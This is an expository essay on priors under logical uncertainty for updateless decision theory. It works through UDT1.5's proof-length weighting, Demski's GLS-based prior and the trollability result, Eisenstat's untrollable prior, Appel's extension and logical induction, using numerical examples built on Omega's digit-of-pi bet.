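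For example, if a proof's weight halves with every extra bit, a natural proof of 1,000 bits outweighs a spurious proof of 1,030 bits by about a billion to one.

This looks like Bayes' theorem, and Slepnev describes a random process that makes it a real application of the theorem. The process generates random proofs in PA, with longer proofs less likely, and discards the invalid ones. A proof of "X implies Y" counts as an arrow from X to Y. The probability of payoff u given action a is the chance that an arrow ends at "U() = u", given that it starts at "A() = a" and ends at some statement of U's value. For each action, these probabilities add up to 1. For the action the agent actually takes, the true payoff has probability 1, because PA does not prove that a true statement implies a false one.

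### UDT1.5

Nothing in this process requires the theory to be consistent. Slepnev and Christiano could therefore draw the proofs from a mixture of theories T₁, T₂, ..., with weights w₁, w₂, ..., some of which might be inconsistent. Slepnev's example of such a theory is PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is even". The resulting decision procedure, called UDT1.5, has two steps:

1. The agent A searches for a program B that gives U the highest expected value, at least approximately, on the assumption that A runs B.
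2. A runs B and returns the result. If A has received an observation, it passes this to B as input.

Let m_i(B, u) be the chance that a random valid proof from T_i proves "if A runs B, then U() = u". The probabilities used in the first step are

P(U() = u | A runs B) = Σ_i w_i m_i(B, u) / Σ_i Σ_v w_i m_i(B, v),

where v ranges over all the possible payoffs. As long as some relevant proof exists, the agent can calculate these probabilities to any desired precision by sampling finitely many proofs. Demski's random-extension prior offers no such estimate. More sampling also does not remove a theory with the wrong digit from the mixture, so the prior comes close to meeting Benson-Tilsen's requirement that it absorb no new facts as the agent refines it.

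The agent chooses a program instead of an action because of the plain bet with the bookmaker. If it chose an action directly, it could only accept or decline, so at even odds it would accept without calculating. Choosing a program lets it also consider calculating first, which is the better policy.

Slepnev took this idea from Wei Dai's UDT2, a 2011 proposal that Dai later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. Dai considered a prisoner's dilemma between two agents, one with vastly more computing time. While deciding, that agent is likely to simulate the other, learn its move, and defect. Dai thought that the agent with less time should turn itself into a program K, which simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within some time limit. UDT2 therefore chooses both a program to become and how long to think before becoming it. Dai was not very happy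 with the proposal. Slepnev kept the choice of program but dropped the choice of thinking time, and numbered his algorithm 1.5 in case it turned out to be wrong.

### Two theories about one digit

Slepnev's post contains no numerical example, so the calculations below are new and apply its formula to the running example. Let T₀ be PA plus "the digit is 0" and T₁ be PA plus "the digit is 1". Each theory has weight 1/2, and the weight of a proof halves with every extra bit.

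For a program that always pays, T₀ has a short proof that the agent loses $100, and T₁ has a short proof that it wins $10,000. If the two proofs are equally long, each outcome has probability 1/2 and paying has an expected value of $4,950. A program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is 1 receives nothing in either theory, since Omega predicts that it would refuse if the digit were 0.

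In the plain bet, the program that calculates first does better. Its calculation returns 1 in T₁ and 0 in T₀, so it wins $10,000 in T₁ and loses nothing in T₀. This works because the calculation's result follows from the axiom about the digit in each theory, whereas a prior based on a separate coin toss for every sentence leaves the digit and the result unconnected. UDT1.5 therefore pays Omega but calculates before answering the bookmaker, as Slepnev intended.

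These results assume proofs of equal length. The formula pools the proofs from both theories before dividing, so a theory loses influence if its proof is longer. Suppose the proof in T₁ is 10 bits longer than the proof in T₀. It then has 1/1,024 of the weight, and the even odds become 1 to 1,024. The value of paying falls to

10,100/1,025 − 100 ≈ −$90,

and the agent refuses. With 6 extra bits, paying is still worth about $55, but with 7 it is worth about −$22. One additional character in ordinary eight-bit text would be enough to change the agent's decision.

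A difference of this size is likely in Omega's bet. If the digit is 0, Omega takes the $100. If it is 1, Omega first has to predict what the agent would have done on a 0, so the proof in T₁ probably needs extra lines about this prediction. Those lines reduce the probability that the digit is 1, even though they are unrelated to pi.

Slepnev claims that the algorithm works "given a suitable prior", and one could compensate for the 10 bits by giving T₁ a weight 1,024 times that of T₀. However, the correction would have to be different for other bets and other programs. It would be better to calculate the probabilities within each theory first and then average them with the fixed weights:

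P(U() = u | A runs B) = Σ_i w_i [m_i(B, u) / Σ_v m_i(B, v)].

With this formula, paying is again worth $4,950 even if one proof is much longer than the other. But the agent must now find at least one relevant proof in every theory with appreciable weight. If the shortest such proof is 1,000 bits long, random sampling will take about 2^1,000 attempts to find it, and if there is no such proof, the search will never end. Slepnev's original formula lets the agent stop once the proofs it hasn't found can make little difference.

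Neither formula determines the weights of the theories. Suppose Omega bets on whether a certain block of three decimal digits is 777. Someone has to decide to give PA plus "the block is 777" a weight of about 1/1,000 rather than 1/2. T₀ and T₁ also cover only one digit. If Omega might choose any of a thousand binary digits, a mixture that covers every combination needs 2^1,000 theories. Choosing the mixture therefore raises the same question that Garrabrant and colleagues raise about relaxed consistency.

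### When a refutation is short

If the digit is 0, then T₁ is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including the sentence that an agent wins $10,000 by refusing. Such a proof first refutes "the digit is 1" and then derives the payoff from the contradiction. These proofs have negligible weight, less than 2^−1,000,000 of the total, if the refutation needs a million steps, but they become important if it is about as short as the direct proofs.

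Suppose the only possible payoffs are −$100, $0 and $10,000, and each has a proof in T₁ that goes through the contradiction. Let x be the weight of each such proof divided by the weight of a direct proof. The direct proofs in T₀ and T₁ are equally long. Under Slepnev's formula, paying is then worth $9,900(1 + x)/(2 + 3x) and refusing is worth $9,900x/(2 + 3x).

| Proofs through the contradiction | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
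|---|---|---|
| Far longer than direct proofs | $4,950 | $0 |
| The same length | $3,960 | $1,980 |
| 10 bits shorter | $3,301 | $3,298 |

An inconsistent theory has more proofs than a consistent one, so T₁ gains weight as its refutation gets shorter. In the last row, T₁ has almost all the weight and makes the three payoffs about equally likely for every program. Paying is still worth $3 more than refusing, but small accidental differences in proof length can reverse this. If the proof that refusing wins $10,000 is one bit shorter than the other proofs that use the contradiction, refusing is worth about $4,973 and the agent refuses.

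Averaging within each theory changes the result. T₁ keeps half the weight, but the values of paying and refusing under T₁ get closer together as x grows, while under T₀ paying still loses $100. The agent refuses once x is greater than 33, which means the proofs through the contradiction are at least 6 bits shorter than the direct ones. Refusing may be the right choice when the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1, but the agent refuses because T₁ has become uninformative, not because the agent has recognized that the digit is obvious.

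If payoffs have no upper limit, even a very long refutation is a problem. From a contradiction, T₁ can prove that the payoff is 10^(10^100) dollars. In a language with a compact notation for large numbers, stating this payoff barely lengthens the proof, and its size more than makes up for the low weight of a proof with millions of lines. T₁ can prove the same about every program, so these absurd payoffs determine the expected values. To use UDT1.5, an agent would have to limit the possible payoffs in advance.

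### Short proofs of wrong counterfactuals

UDT1.5 also assumes that the shorter of two conflicting proofs is the better guide to what would happen. Scott Garrabrant later conjectured a version of this, that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B is a genuine counterfactual consequence of A.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. The agent gets 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and it gets 5 for action 2. It takes action 1 only if it finds a proof in PA that action 1 leads to 10. PA is consistent, so it seems clear that the agent would get 10 if it took action 1, but PA proves that it would get 0.

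To see why, suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Since it does not get 0, PA is consistent. Since it takes action 1, it found a proof in PA that action 1 leads to 10. PA can verify that the agent found this proof, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. Adding the supposition to PA therefore gives a consistent theory. This means that PA together with the supposition proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the supposition.

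The example also works if the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 then grows only logarithmically with n. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. A rule that gives shorter proofs more weight would therefore assign almost all probability to the wrong payoff. According to the post, the mistake comes from reasoning backward from the action to its cause. In the short proof, the agent's action implies that its search succeeded, and the success of the search then implies conclusions about PA.

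*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries a different measure. Let d(A) be the length of the shortest proof of A from a given set of axioms, which may be inconsistent. The value of A is

d(not A) / (d(A) + d(not A)).

This measure is much less sensitive to small differences in proof length than UDT1.5's weights. If the two proofs are 1,000 and 1,010 bits long, the better-supported sentence has a value of about 0.502, whereas exponential weights would give it odds of 1,024 to 1. The measure also handles the previous example correctly if one adds the consistency of PA to the axioms. According to a later note at the top of the post, another counterexample defeats this version too.

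With this measure, a short contradiction in the axioms keeps every value some distance from 0 and 1, so an easily refuted assumption supports few firm conclusions. The post suggests this might be an advantage, but gives naive set theory as a case where it seems wrong. Before Russell's paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently from its axioms because they had not noticed that these lead quickly to a contradiction. The measure, however, depends on the shortest proof that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Similarly, an undiscovered short refutation of "the digit is 1" would affect UDT1.5's exact probabilities as much as a known one.

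Proof lengths may not behave like probabilities. *Counterfactual Induction*, which adapts logical induction to counterfactuals of this kind, considers four events of which exactly one must happen. Its conditions on proof-based values appear to allow a value of about 1/2 for every group of one, two or three events. The values of the four groups of three would then add up to about 2, but under any probability distribution they must add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the groups. The post therefore replaces probabilities with "valuations", which only require the value of "A or B" to be at most the sum of the values of A and B. This fits proof lengths, since one can refute "A or B" by refuting A and B separately, though a shorter refutation may exist. But an updateless agent ranks policies by expected utility, which requires additive probabilities.

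### Demski's search for a different prior

Demski kept the outline of UDT1.5, in which the agent looks for a program with high expected utility, but wanted a different prior. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski accepts that a prior over impossible worlds will include some nonsense, but argues that it needs more structure than assigning probability 1/2 to everything. Demski writes of the workshop prior, "I don't see that it gets me the properties I want."

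Demski wanted an updateless agent to act like an ordinary updating agent wherever impossible worlds don't affect the outcome. When such an agent proves more theorems and improves its approximation, the original prior should endorse the improved version as the right response to the new information. UDT1.5 passes observations to the program B, but Slepnev gives no rule for conditioning the mixture of theories on a theorem, so this endorsement isn't guaranteed. Slepnev replied that he was not too attached to the workshop's prior and was very happy that Demski was trying to design a better one.

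## Treating proofs as evidence

One way to get a prior that endorses the agent's later improvements, as Demski wanted, is to start from a prior that respects only propositional logic and have the agent learn the rest of mathematics. The agent then treats each proof as evidence by conditioning on the proof's existence. Philosophers have worked on the same idea. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) builds on Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage to develop a version of Bayesianism for people who do not know every logical truth and who update their probabilities when they learn one.

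### Proofs from inside and outside

Christiano's paradox of ignorance shows why the source of a proof can matter when it shouldn't. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* retells it from section 6.1.5 of the 2014 report on non-omniscience. In the paradox, a strong reasoner learns less than a weak one from a slow machine that checks single cases of a general law. Suppose both agents give the law probability 1/10, and think each case has a 1/2 chance of holding if the law is false. The weaker agent watches the machine confirm ten small cases, and its odds on the law rise from 1 to 9 to 1,024 to 9, a probability of about 0.99. The stronger agent proved the first thousand cases while calculating its prior, so it learns nothing from the machine's early answers. If those proofs left its probability for the law at 1/10, it has to wait for case 1,001, which might take the machine years.

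So the same fact changes an agent's probabilities by different amounts depending on whether it comes from the agent's own theorem-prover or from an outside machine. According to the abstract MIRI published, Christiano's report is also about how ordinary observations can be evidence for abstract mathematical facts. A theory of that kind needs to explain how the two sources of evidence combine.

*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* disputes that there is a paradox. It argues that the stronger agent is right to treat the small cases as weaker evidence for the general law, because it knows other reasons why they hold, and these compete with the law as explanations. One commenter replied that the law gains little if a single explanation covers the small cases and none of the large ones, but should become more probable if every case holds for a separate reason,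 because it is then a growing coincidence that they all hold. Another commenter pointed out that in Christiano's example the agent has simply calculated each case, which gives it no reason to think that the small cases are special. This seems right to me as a reading of the example, though it doesn't show how to build a prior that behaves this way.

The post itself proposes averaging an agent's conclusions over every order in which it could have learned the facts, so that the order no longer matters.

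### Naturalistic logical updates

In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski answers the paradox by treating the agent's own theorem-prover as an ordinary source of evidence. When the theorem-prover finds a proof of A, the agent conditions its prior on □A, the sentence "PA proves A". When an outside machine reports a proof of A, the report makes □A very probable, and the agent's other probabilities change in almost the same way. A proof of φ(7) therefore supports the general law almost equally well whichever machine finds it.

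This works only if □A has the right effect on A. Demski states the requirement for sets of sentences of which exactly one is true. Let E say that exactly one of A₁, ..., A_k is true, and suppose PA really does prove E. The prior has a naturalistic logical update if

P(A₁ | □E) + ... + P(A_k | □E) = 1.

Many theorems fit this form. For instance, "A implies B" is true if and only if exactly one of "not A" and "A and B" is true. If the agent conditioned on E itself, the equation would follow from propositional logic alone. Conditioning on □E demands more, because the prior has to relate the existence of a proof of E to the truth of E. The requirement covers only sets for which PA proves E, since an agent that conditioned on arbitrary claims of this kind could end up with claims that nothing satisfies.

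Slepnev was suspicious of conditioning on a sentence's provability rather than its truth. Demski replied that an updateless agent would not endorse a rule that made it treat whatever it later proved as true. The agent does not trust its future theorem-prover unconditionally, so it would rewrite itself to remove the rule. It can, however, endorse learning that a proof exists and drawing whatever conclusions its prior assigns to the proof's existence.

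The property also means that an updateless agent with this prior evaluates the part of a policy's expected utility that comes from worlds where PA proves E exactly as an agent that had already conditioned on □E would. If those worlds have almost no influence on any others, the two agents choose nearly the same actions in them. Omega's bet is an exception because the agent's action in one world affects its payoff in another.

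### Sampling with a logic of provability

Demski's construction samples sentences as the earlier random-extension prior does, but uses a weaker consistency check based on a logic called GLS. To apply the check, a program joins the sentences with "and", then keeps only "and", "or", "not" and "PA proves" and replaces each remaining part with a letter. GLS contains every principle about PA's proofs that can be written in this form and is true whatever sentences the letters stand for. One such principle is □A → A, which means that if PA proves A, then A is true.

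Consistency with GLS is decidable, unlike consistency with PA. To calculate P(A), a program can follow the tree of possible draws and close a branch as soon as it contains A or "not A". At least one of the two is always consistent with the sentences kept so far. If A and "not A" each have weight 1/1,000, every draw has at least that chance of closing the branch, and the branches still open after 7,000 draws hold less than 0.1 per cent of the probability. So the program can bound its error, which is impossible for any prior that is coherent over PA.

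The more familiar provability logic, GL, describes what PA can prove about its own proofs. It lacks the general principle □A → A because, by Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves A, then A" only when PA proves A. A theory consistent with GL can therefore contain both "PA proves that the digit is 0" and "the digit is 1". An agent with a prior built from GL might learn that PA proves the digit is 0 and still assign probability 1/2 to the digit being 0. Demski also objected to GL's rule for inferring □A from A, because applying it to randomly drawn sentences would make every sentence either provable or refutable.

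GLS gives the agent more confidence in PA than PA can justify, since it implies that PA is consistent. Demski compares this to reasoning about PA using PA plus the statement that PA is consistent. The confidence doesn't extend to proofs in the stronger system, so it doesn't run into Löb's theorem.

The agent chooses a policy by searching for a program as in UDT1.5, using the new prior. Demski assumes that utilities are natural numbers so that the language can describe them. If the machine has room for only finitely many programs, the search is computable but far too slow to carry out.

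### What this prior expects in the two bets

GLS represents "the digit is 1" as a single letter, and its consistency check does not use the sentence's internal structure. The sentence therefore keeps a probability near 1/2 however precisely the agent calculates the prior. In this respect the prior meets Benson-Tilsen's requirement that refinement should add no mathematical facts.

It also does better than separate coin tosses in the plain bet. Suppose the prior gives a 45 per cent chance that PA proves the digit is 1, a 45 per cent chance that PA proves it is 0, and a 10 per cent chance that PA proves neither, with even odds on the digit in that case. (PA does settle the digit, but GLS cannot prove that it does.) Consider a program that accepts the bookmaker's bet unless it finds a proof that the digit is 0. If it finds a proof whenever there is one, its expected value is 0.5 × $10,000 −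 0.05 × $100 = $4,995, compared with $4,950 for accepting blindly. The agent chooses to calculate because □A → A ensures that whatever PA proves is true.

Omega's offer is harder, because the prior must contain the consequences of paying in a world where the digit is different. These consequences are also hidden inside letters, so the agent has to get them by conditioning on proofs. Suppose the digit is 0. PA proves from the rules of the game that if the digit is 1 and the agent's policy is to pay, the agent wins $10,000. An agent that conditions on this theorem, and on the similar one for the digit 0, values paying at about $4,950. But PA also proves that if the digit is 1 and the agent's policy is to pay, the agent wins nothing, because the digit is not 1. Conditioning on both theorems rules out every world in which the digit is 1 and the agent's policy is to pay, so paying is then worth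 −$100.

Whether this prior serves as a commitment prior depends on which theorems the agent conditions on before it fixes its policy. UDT1.5 gives less weight to long proofs, which is meant to keep out misleading implications, while Demski's update treats all proofs alike.

### Unsuccessful searches

Demski noted that the construction lacks inductive coherence, so an agent may fail to recognize a simple pattern of theorems until it proves them one by one. Demski also had no proof that the probabilities converge as the agent conditions on more theorems, or that the limit would be coherent if they did.

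Nor does the agent learn from failure. A mathematician who searches for a long time without finding a proof of A normally becomes less confident of A. To capture this, let □ₙA say that A has a proof of length at most n. Any propositionally coherent prior satisfies

P(A) = P(A | □ₙA) P(□ₙA) + P(A | not □ₙA) P(not □ₙA).

If A starts at probability 0.5 and has a 0.2 chance of having a short proof, which would make A certain, then an unsuccessful search for one lowers A's probability to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. For a logical coin, an equally long search for a refutation would normally fail too, and the probability would return to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

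The equation has this effect only if a short proof of A makes A certain. Demski therefore proposed a bounded version of the naturalistic update, with □ₙE in place of □E, and expected that additional rules about bounded proofs would make this version work. He left open whether the sampling process would remain computable with those rules, and the decidability of GLS does not settle the question.

### Misleading with true theorems

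Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* showed that the agent's probabilities may never converge. Someone who reveals only true theorems, in a well-chosen order, can push them up and down forever. Demski calls this person a troll.

The argument is simplest for an agent that conditions directly on theorems, a version due mainly to Garrabrant. Let P be any computable, propositionally coherent prior that gives no theorem of PA probability 0, and let x be a sentence with probability strictly between 0 and 1. The troll lowers the probability of x as follows.

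1. The troll finds a theorem t with P(t | x) no greater than 1/2. There must be one. Otherwise all theorems would be above 1/2 and all refutable sentences below it, and P would separate the two sets, which no computable function can do.
2. The troll shows the agent a proof of "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is.
3. The agent conditions on it. Worlds where x is false all survive, since the implication holds in them automatically. Of the worlds where x is true, only those where t is also true survive, and they have at most half the weight.

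The odds on x have now fallen by at least half. The agent's new distribution meets the same conditions as the old one, so the troll can repeat the procedure. Applying it to "not x" raises the odds on x instead. Demski compares the effect to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. The paradox follows from the axiom of choice, so someone who finds the paradox implausible may come to doubt the axiom.

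Conditioning on a fixed, finite set of theorems gives the same result in any order. But the supply of theorems never runs out, so the order determines which ones the agent has seen at any given time. If x is undecidable, the troll can halve its odds n times, double them n times, and repeat with a larger n, so that the probability of x never settles. If x is decidable, a proof or refutation eventually stops this, but until then the agent can be arbitrarily wrong. Like the troll's theorems, the misleading theorem about Omega's payoff starts from a false assumption and adds a consequence that the agent did not expect.

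Conditioning on □t offers only slight protection against the troll. If an agent's prior is consistent with GLS, the troll can lower the probability of "PA does not refute x", which also lowers the probability of x because x implies that sentence. This requires the agent to assign some probability to x being provable and some to x being refutable. Demski proves that for some undecidable sentences this condition holds forever.

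### Predicting the troll

Someone at MIRI suggested that the agent errs by ignoring how the troll selects theorems. A person who sees only red balls drawn from a pit will not conclude that most of the balls are red if they know someone is picking out the red ones. An agent that expected a stream of theorems unfavorable to x might likewise discount them.

*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* shows that this doesn't work. The troll can go through all the theorems of PA in a fixed, predictable order and prove "x implies t" for each theorem t, without looking for ones the agent finds improbable. Each proof multiplies the odds on x by the probability, given x and the earlier implications, that the new implication holds. The product of these factors is the probability, given x, that all the implications hold, and therefore that every theorem of PA is true. If this product were positive, the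 prior would have a positive chance of producing a complete, consistent theory containing PA, but no computable process has such a chance. The product is therefore 0, so the odds on x fall toward 0.

The result holds even if the agent has far more computing power than the troll. An agent can protect itself by proving the theorems first, provided that the troll does not influence the agent's search order. But Demski's main concern was that the agent's own theorem-prover might produce results in a bad order even without outside influence.

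For a while, this left two aims in conflict. Demski argued that an agent has an incentive to rewrite itself if it responds to proofs by some rule other than conditioning, but an agent that conditions on proofs is open to manipulation. Demski found the result "concerning but not yet totally damning".

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat avoided this problem by changing what the agent conditions on. The construction in *An Untrollable Mathematician* draws sentences from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence positive probability, and rejects any that are propositionally inconsistent with the earlier ones. The probability of A is the chance that A appears somewhere in the sequence. This is Demski's 2012 process with a weaker consistency check. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which the agent learns things. When the agent learns its nth fact, A, it conditions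 on "the nth sentence in the sequence is A", which is a stronger condition than A being true.

After this update, the agent's probabilities are those of a process that starts with the sentences learned so far and keeps drawing from μ. If A is consistent with those sentences, it could be drawn next, so its probability is at least μ(A). For the same reason, A's probability is at most 1 − μ(not A) if "not A" is consistent with them. Both bounds hold whichever theorems the agent learns, until the learned sentences imply A or "not A".

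A troll that proves many implications from A has less effect here than it would with separate coin tosses, because a single draw of A brings all its consequences with it. With separate coin tosses, A survives only if every consequence happens to land on "true". Suppose the troll proves 200 implications from "the digit is 1" to unrelated theorems, and that "the digit is 1", the theorems, and the negations of all these sentences each have weight 1/1,000. The digit comes out as 1 if the process draws that sentence before its negation and before the negation of any of the 200 consequences. Ignoring other sentences, the chance is about 1 in 202. With separate coins, it would be about 1 in 2^200.

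Eisenstat also proved that the probabilities converge as the agent keeps learning, and that the limit depends only on which sentences it eventually learns, not on the order in which it learns them. If it eventually learns every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent over PA.

The proof starts with a sentence A that the agent never settles. A commenter's version chooses a finite set Φ of sentences that has almost all the weight of μ. If A and its negation each have weight 0.01, and the sentences outside Φ have a total weight of 0.0001, the process has at least a 99 per cent chance of drawing A or its negation before anything outside Φ. Φ has only finitely many truth assignments, so the agent eventually rules out all the ones it ever will. After that, new theorems can affect A only through sentences outside Φ, and the process will probably settle A before it reaches any of these, so the probability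 of A can hardly change.

### Limits that are too wide

In the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation of the result, a commenter objected that the result prevents less trolling than its name suggests. The weights in μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above, say, 0.01. The limits on the other sentences' probabilities are so wide that a troll might still move those probabilities from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and back before they settle.

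The troll can make the agent refuse Omega's bet without teaching it anything that bears on pi. After the troll's 200 implications, the agent gives the digit 1 a probability of about 1/202, so the expected value of paying is 10,100/202 − 100 = −$50. The lower limit of 1/1,000 doesn't prevent the refusal, because it is below the break-even probability of 1/101.

An updateless agent can avoid this by judging its policy using the prior it had before learning anything, which gave the digit roughly even odds. But it then faces the same difficulty as with GLS, because the initial prior does not connect the digit to Omega's payment. The theorems that supply the connection come with others that imply paying wins nothing. Eisenstat's theorem guarantees that an agent which learns all of them, in any order, will eventually reach the correct digit, which a commitment prior should not do.

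The prior also assumes that the agent learns in an unrealistic way. Another commenter called its escape "a bit cheaty", because the agent always expects the next fact to be a fresh draw from μ, however one-sided the previous facts have been. The agent therefore misjudges the value of calculating. Suppose the bookmaker allows time for ten new facts. With the weights above, the prior gives only about a 2 per cent chance that one of them will be the digit, even if the agent is about to run the program that computes it. Waiting for the answer seems to add about $1 to the value of the plain bet, when it actually adds $50.

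### Programs as constraints

Eisenstat's prior checks only propositional logic, so it cannot learn that some program reliably prints true sentences. The modified Demski prior can learn this because it draws whole programs that print lists of sentences. In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel tries to combine the two priors, crediting discussions with Daniel Demski.

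To estimate the probability of A, one has to know roughly when the process will reach A or its negation. Programs that print sentences would prevent this, because they might print either one after any length of time. Appel therefore uses programs that read a string of sentences and accept or reject it within a time limit that depends on the string's length. One such program checks propositional consistency. Another rejects any string that contains both "program T prints A" and "not A", which amounts to trusting T.

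The process keeps a pool of these tests and repeats the following steps.

1. It draws a program at random and adds it to the pool if it keeps to the time limit and accepts all the sentences so far.
2. It draws a sentence A and runs every test on the string extended by A and on the string extended by "not A". It discards tests that run out of time or reject both.
3. It compares the total weight of the tests that accept only A with that of the tests that accept only "not A", chooses between the two sentences at random in that proportion, and discards the tests on the losing side.

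As the agent conditions on theorems, it discards the tests they violate, while the tests they always pass keep their weight. Appel expects this process to learn every rule that mathematics obeys and that a program can check within the time limit. The process would also let the agent be uncertain about long formulas of propositional logic, which can be very hard to evaluate. Eisenstat's prior treats the agent as if it had already evaluated them.

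Appel presents these properties as likely rather than proven, and names some problems. A test can work well for a long time and then reject both A and "not A", which forces the process to discard it. An agent that foresees this cannot fully trust the test. The process is also nearly certain to reach any given sentence or its negation by a known time. This makes it poorly suited to predicting an actual sequence of theorems, in which the agent may expect neither to appear for a long time.

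The extension has an advantage as a commitment prior before the agent has seen any evidence. A test that accepts only the digit found by the standard calculation is about as simple as one that accepts only the opposite digit, so neither should dominate at that point. Once the agent has conditioned on many correct digits, the tests that use the correct calculation dominate. The time limit is initially too short for them to compute the millionth digit, but it grows with the string of sentences. When the history is long enough for them to finish, the prior conditioned on it favors the true digit before anyone has reported it.

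### Endorsing a plan without predicting the update

Demski later withdrew part of the case for GLS in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*. The original argument was about an agent planning for the possibility that its future self will have a proof of A. GLS ensures that A is true if PA proves A, but not that PA proves A if the future self appears to have a proof. The prior also includes worlds where the future self has something that looks like a proof but isn't one. The calculation that valued the plain bet at $4,995 assumed that an apparent proof meant PA proved A. To justify this, an agent would need a special link between its theorem-prover and □A, which would not automatically extend to other theorem-provers. This would bring back the difference between internal and external proofs that the naturalistic update was meant to remove.

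Demski also came to think that conditioning on proofs had never been necessary. The argument had run together two ways in which an agent can approve of its later probabilities. It might require them to equal its present probabilities conditional on the new evidence. Or it might only require that plans which are best by the later probabilities also look best now, on the assumption that those will be its probabilities. The second demand is weaker, and it follows from a rule of deference,

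P(A | the later probabilities are f, and f(A) = p) = p.

An agent can satisfy this rule without predicting how it will respond to a particular proof. The rule reduces to ordinary conditioning only if the agent knows exactly what its later probabilities will be for each possible piece of evidence, and an agent with limited computing power usually doesn't. Demski therefore suggested that a logically ignorant prior could have almost no structure beyond deference to a good method of revising probabilities.

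In the plain bet, an agent with such a prior would give even odds that its later self will be sure of 1 or sure of 0, and would expect that self to be right either way, so it would calculate before answering. In Omega's offer, the agent still compares whole policies by its original weights, so knowing that its later self will be right about the digit gives it no reason to refuse. But it also has to know what Omega would do in the world with the other digit. If it leaves that question to its later self too, it needs a way to revise probabilities that still gives sensible answers about that world after the later self has proved which digit is correct.

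## Logical induction and how its beliefs absorb computed facts

A prior that defers to a good method of revising probabilities is only as useful as that method. The best-developed candidate is logical induction (Garrabrant et al., 2016). It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day, and these probabilities become reasonable well before anyone has proofs. In a survey in *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) presents it as one answer to logical uncertainty. His example is a program that has to decide whether to cooperate with another program whose code it can read. It may need to estimate the probability of each action the other program could take before it can prove which one it will take. An agent facing Omega needs the same kind of estimate.

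### Prices and traders

A logical inductor treats each sentence as a stock. A share in a sentence A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. Its price on day n, P_n(A), is the probability the inductor assigns to A that day. A separate program slowly lists theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is a program that writes out an order to buy or sell shares each day, and the order may depend on all prices so far, including that day's. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of marking sentences true or false that respects propositional logic and agrees with the theorems listed so far. Each way gives the holdings a definite value.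 A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 100, the trader can be down by at most $49.50 before then. From that day on, every share is certain to be worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor.

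Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. The trader doesn't need to know which sentence is true or what either one means.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

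The algorithm has to withstand every efficient trader at once. On day n, it does the following.

1. It takes the first n traders from an endless list that includes every efficient trader. The list pairs each program with each polynomial time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit places no order.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than the budget in some world that is still possible.
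3. It combines the copies into a single firm, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^−(k+b).
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders for the day would gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world. These become the prices for day n.

The gains allowed in step 4 add up to less than $1 over all time, so the firm cannot exploit the market. No efficient trader can either, because if some trader's gains grew without limit, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of them, and the rest of the firm could lose at most $2 in total, the sum of each budget times its weight.

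In step 4, the orders depend on the prices and the prices depend on the orders. To ensure that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues require each order to be a continuous function of the prices, so that it cannot jump when a price changes slightly. Suppose a rule raises each price by the number of shares the firm wants to buy, or lowers it by the number the firm wants to sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there are prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation to these prices by trying one list of fractions after another.

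For instance, suppose one trader has weight 1/2 and orders 0.7 − p shares in a sentence with price p, and another has weight 1/4 and orders 0.2 − p. The firm's total order is 0.4 − 0.75p, which is zero at a price of about 53 cents. Without continuity, there might be no such price. For example, a sentence stating that its own price today is below 50 cents is true at 49 cents and false at 50, so traders that could switch abruptly would buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price.

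### What the prices learn

Suppose an efficient program writes out one theorem for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was too low, wait for the proof, and repeat this forever with the same initial dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

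As with the modified Demski prior, this guarantee makes the inductor nearly certain of the nth binary digit of pi by day n, for all large n. A logical coin for day n therefore has to use a later digit. The 2^nth digit (digit 1,048,576 on day 20) is a better choice, because 2^n is easy to write down but the known methods need more than 2^n steps to find the digit.

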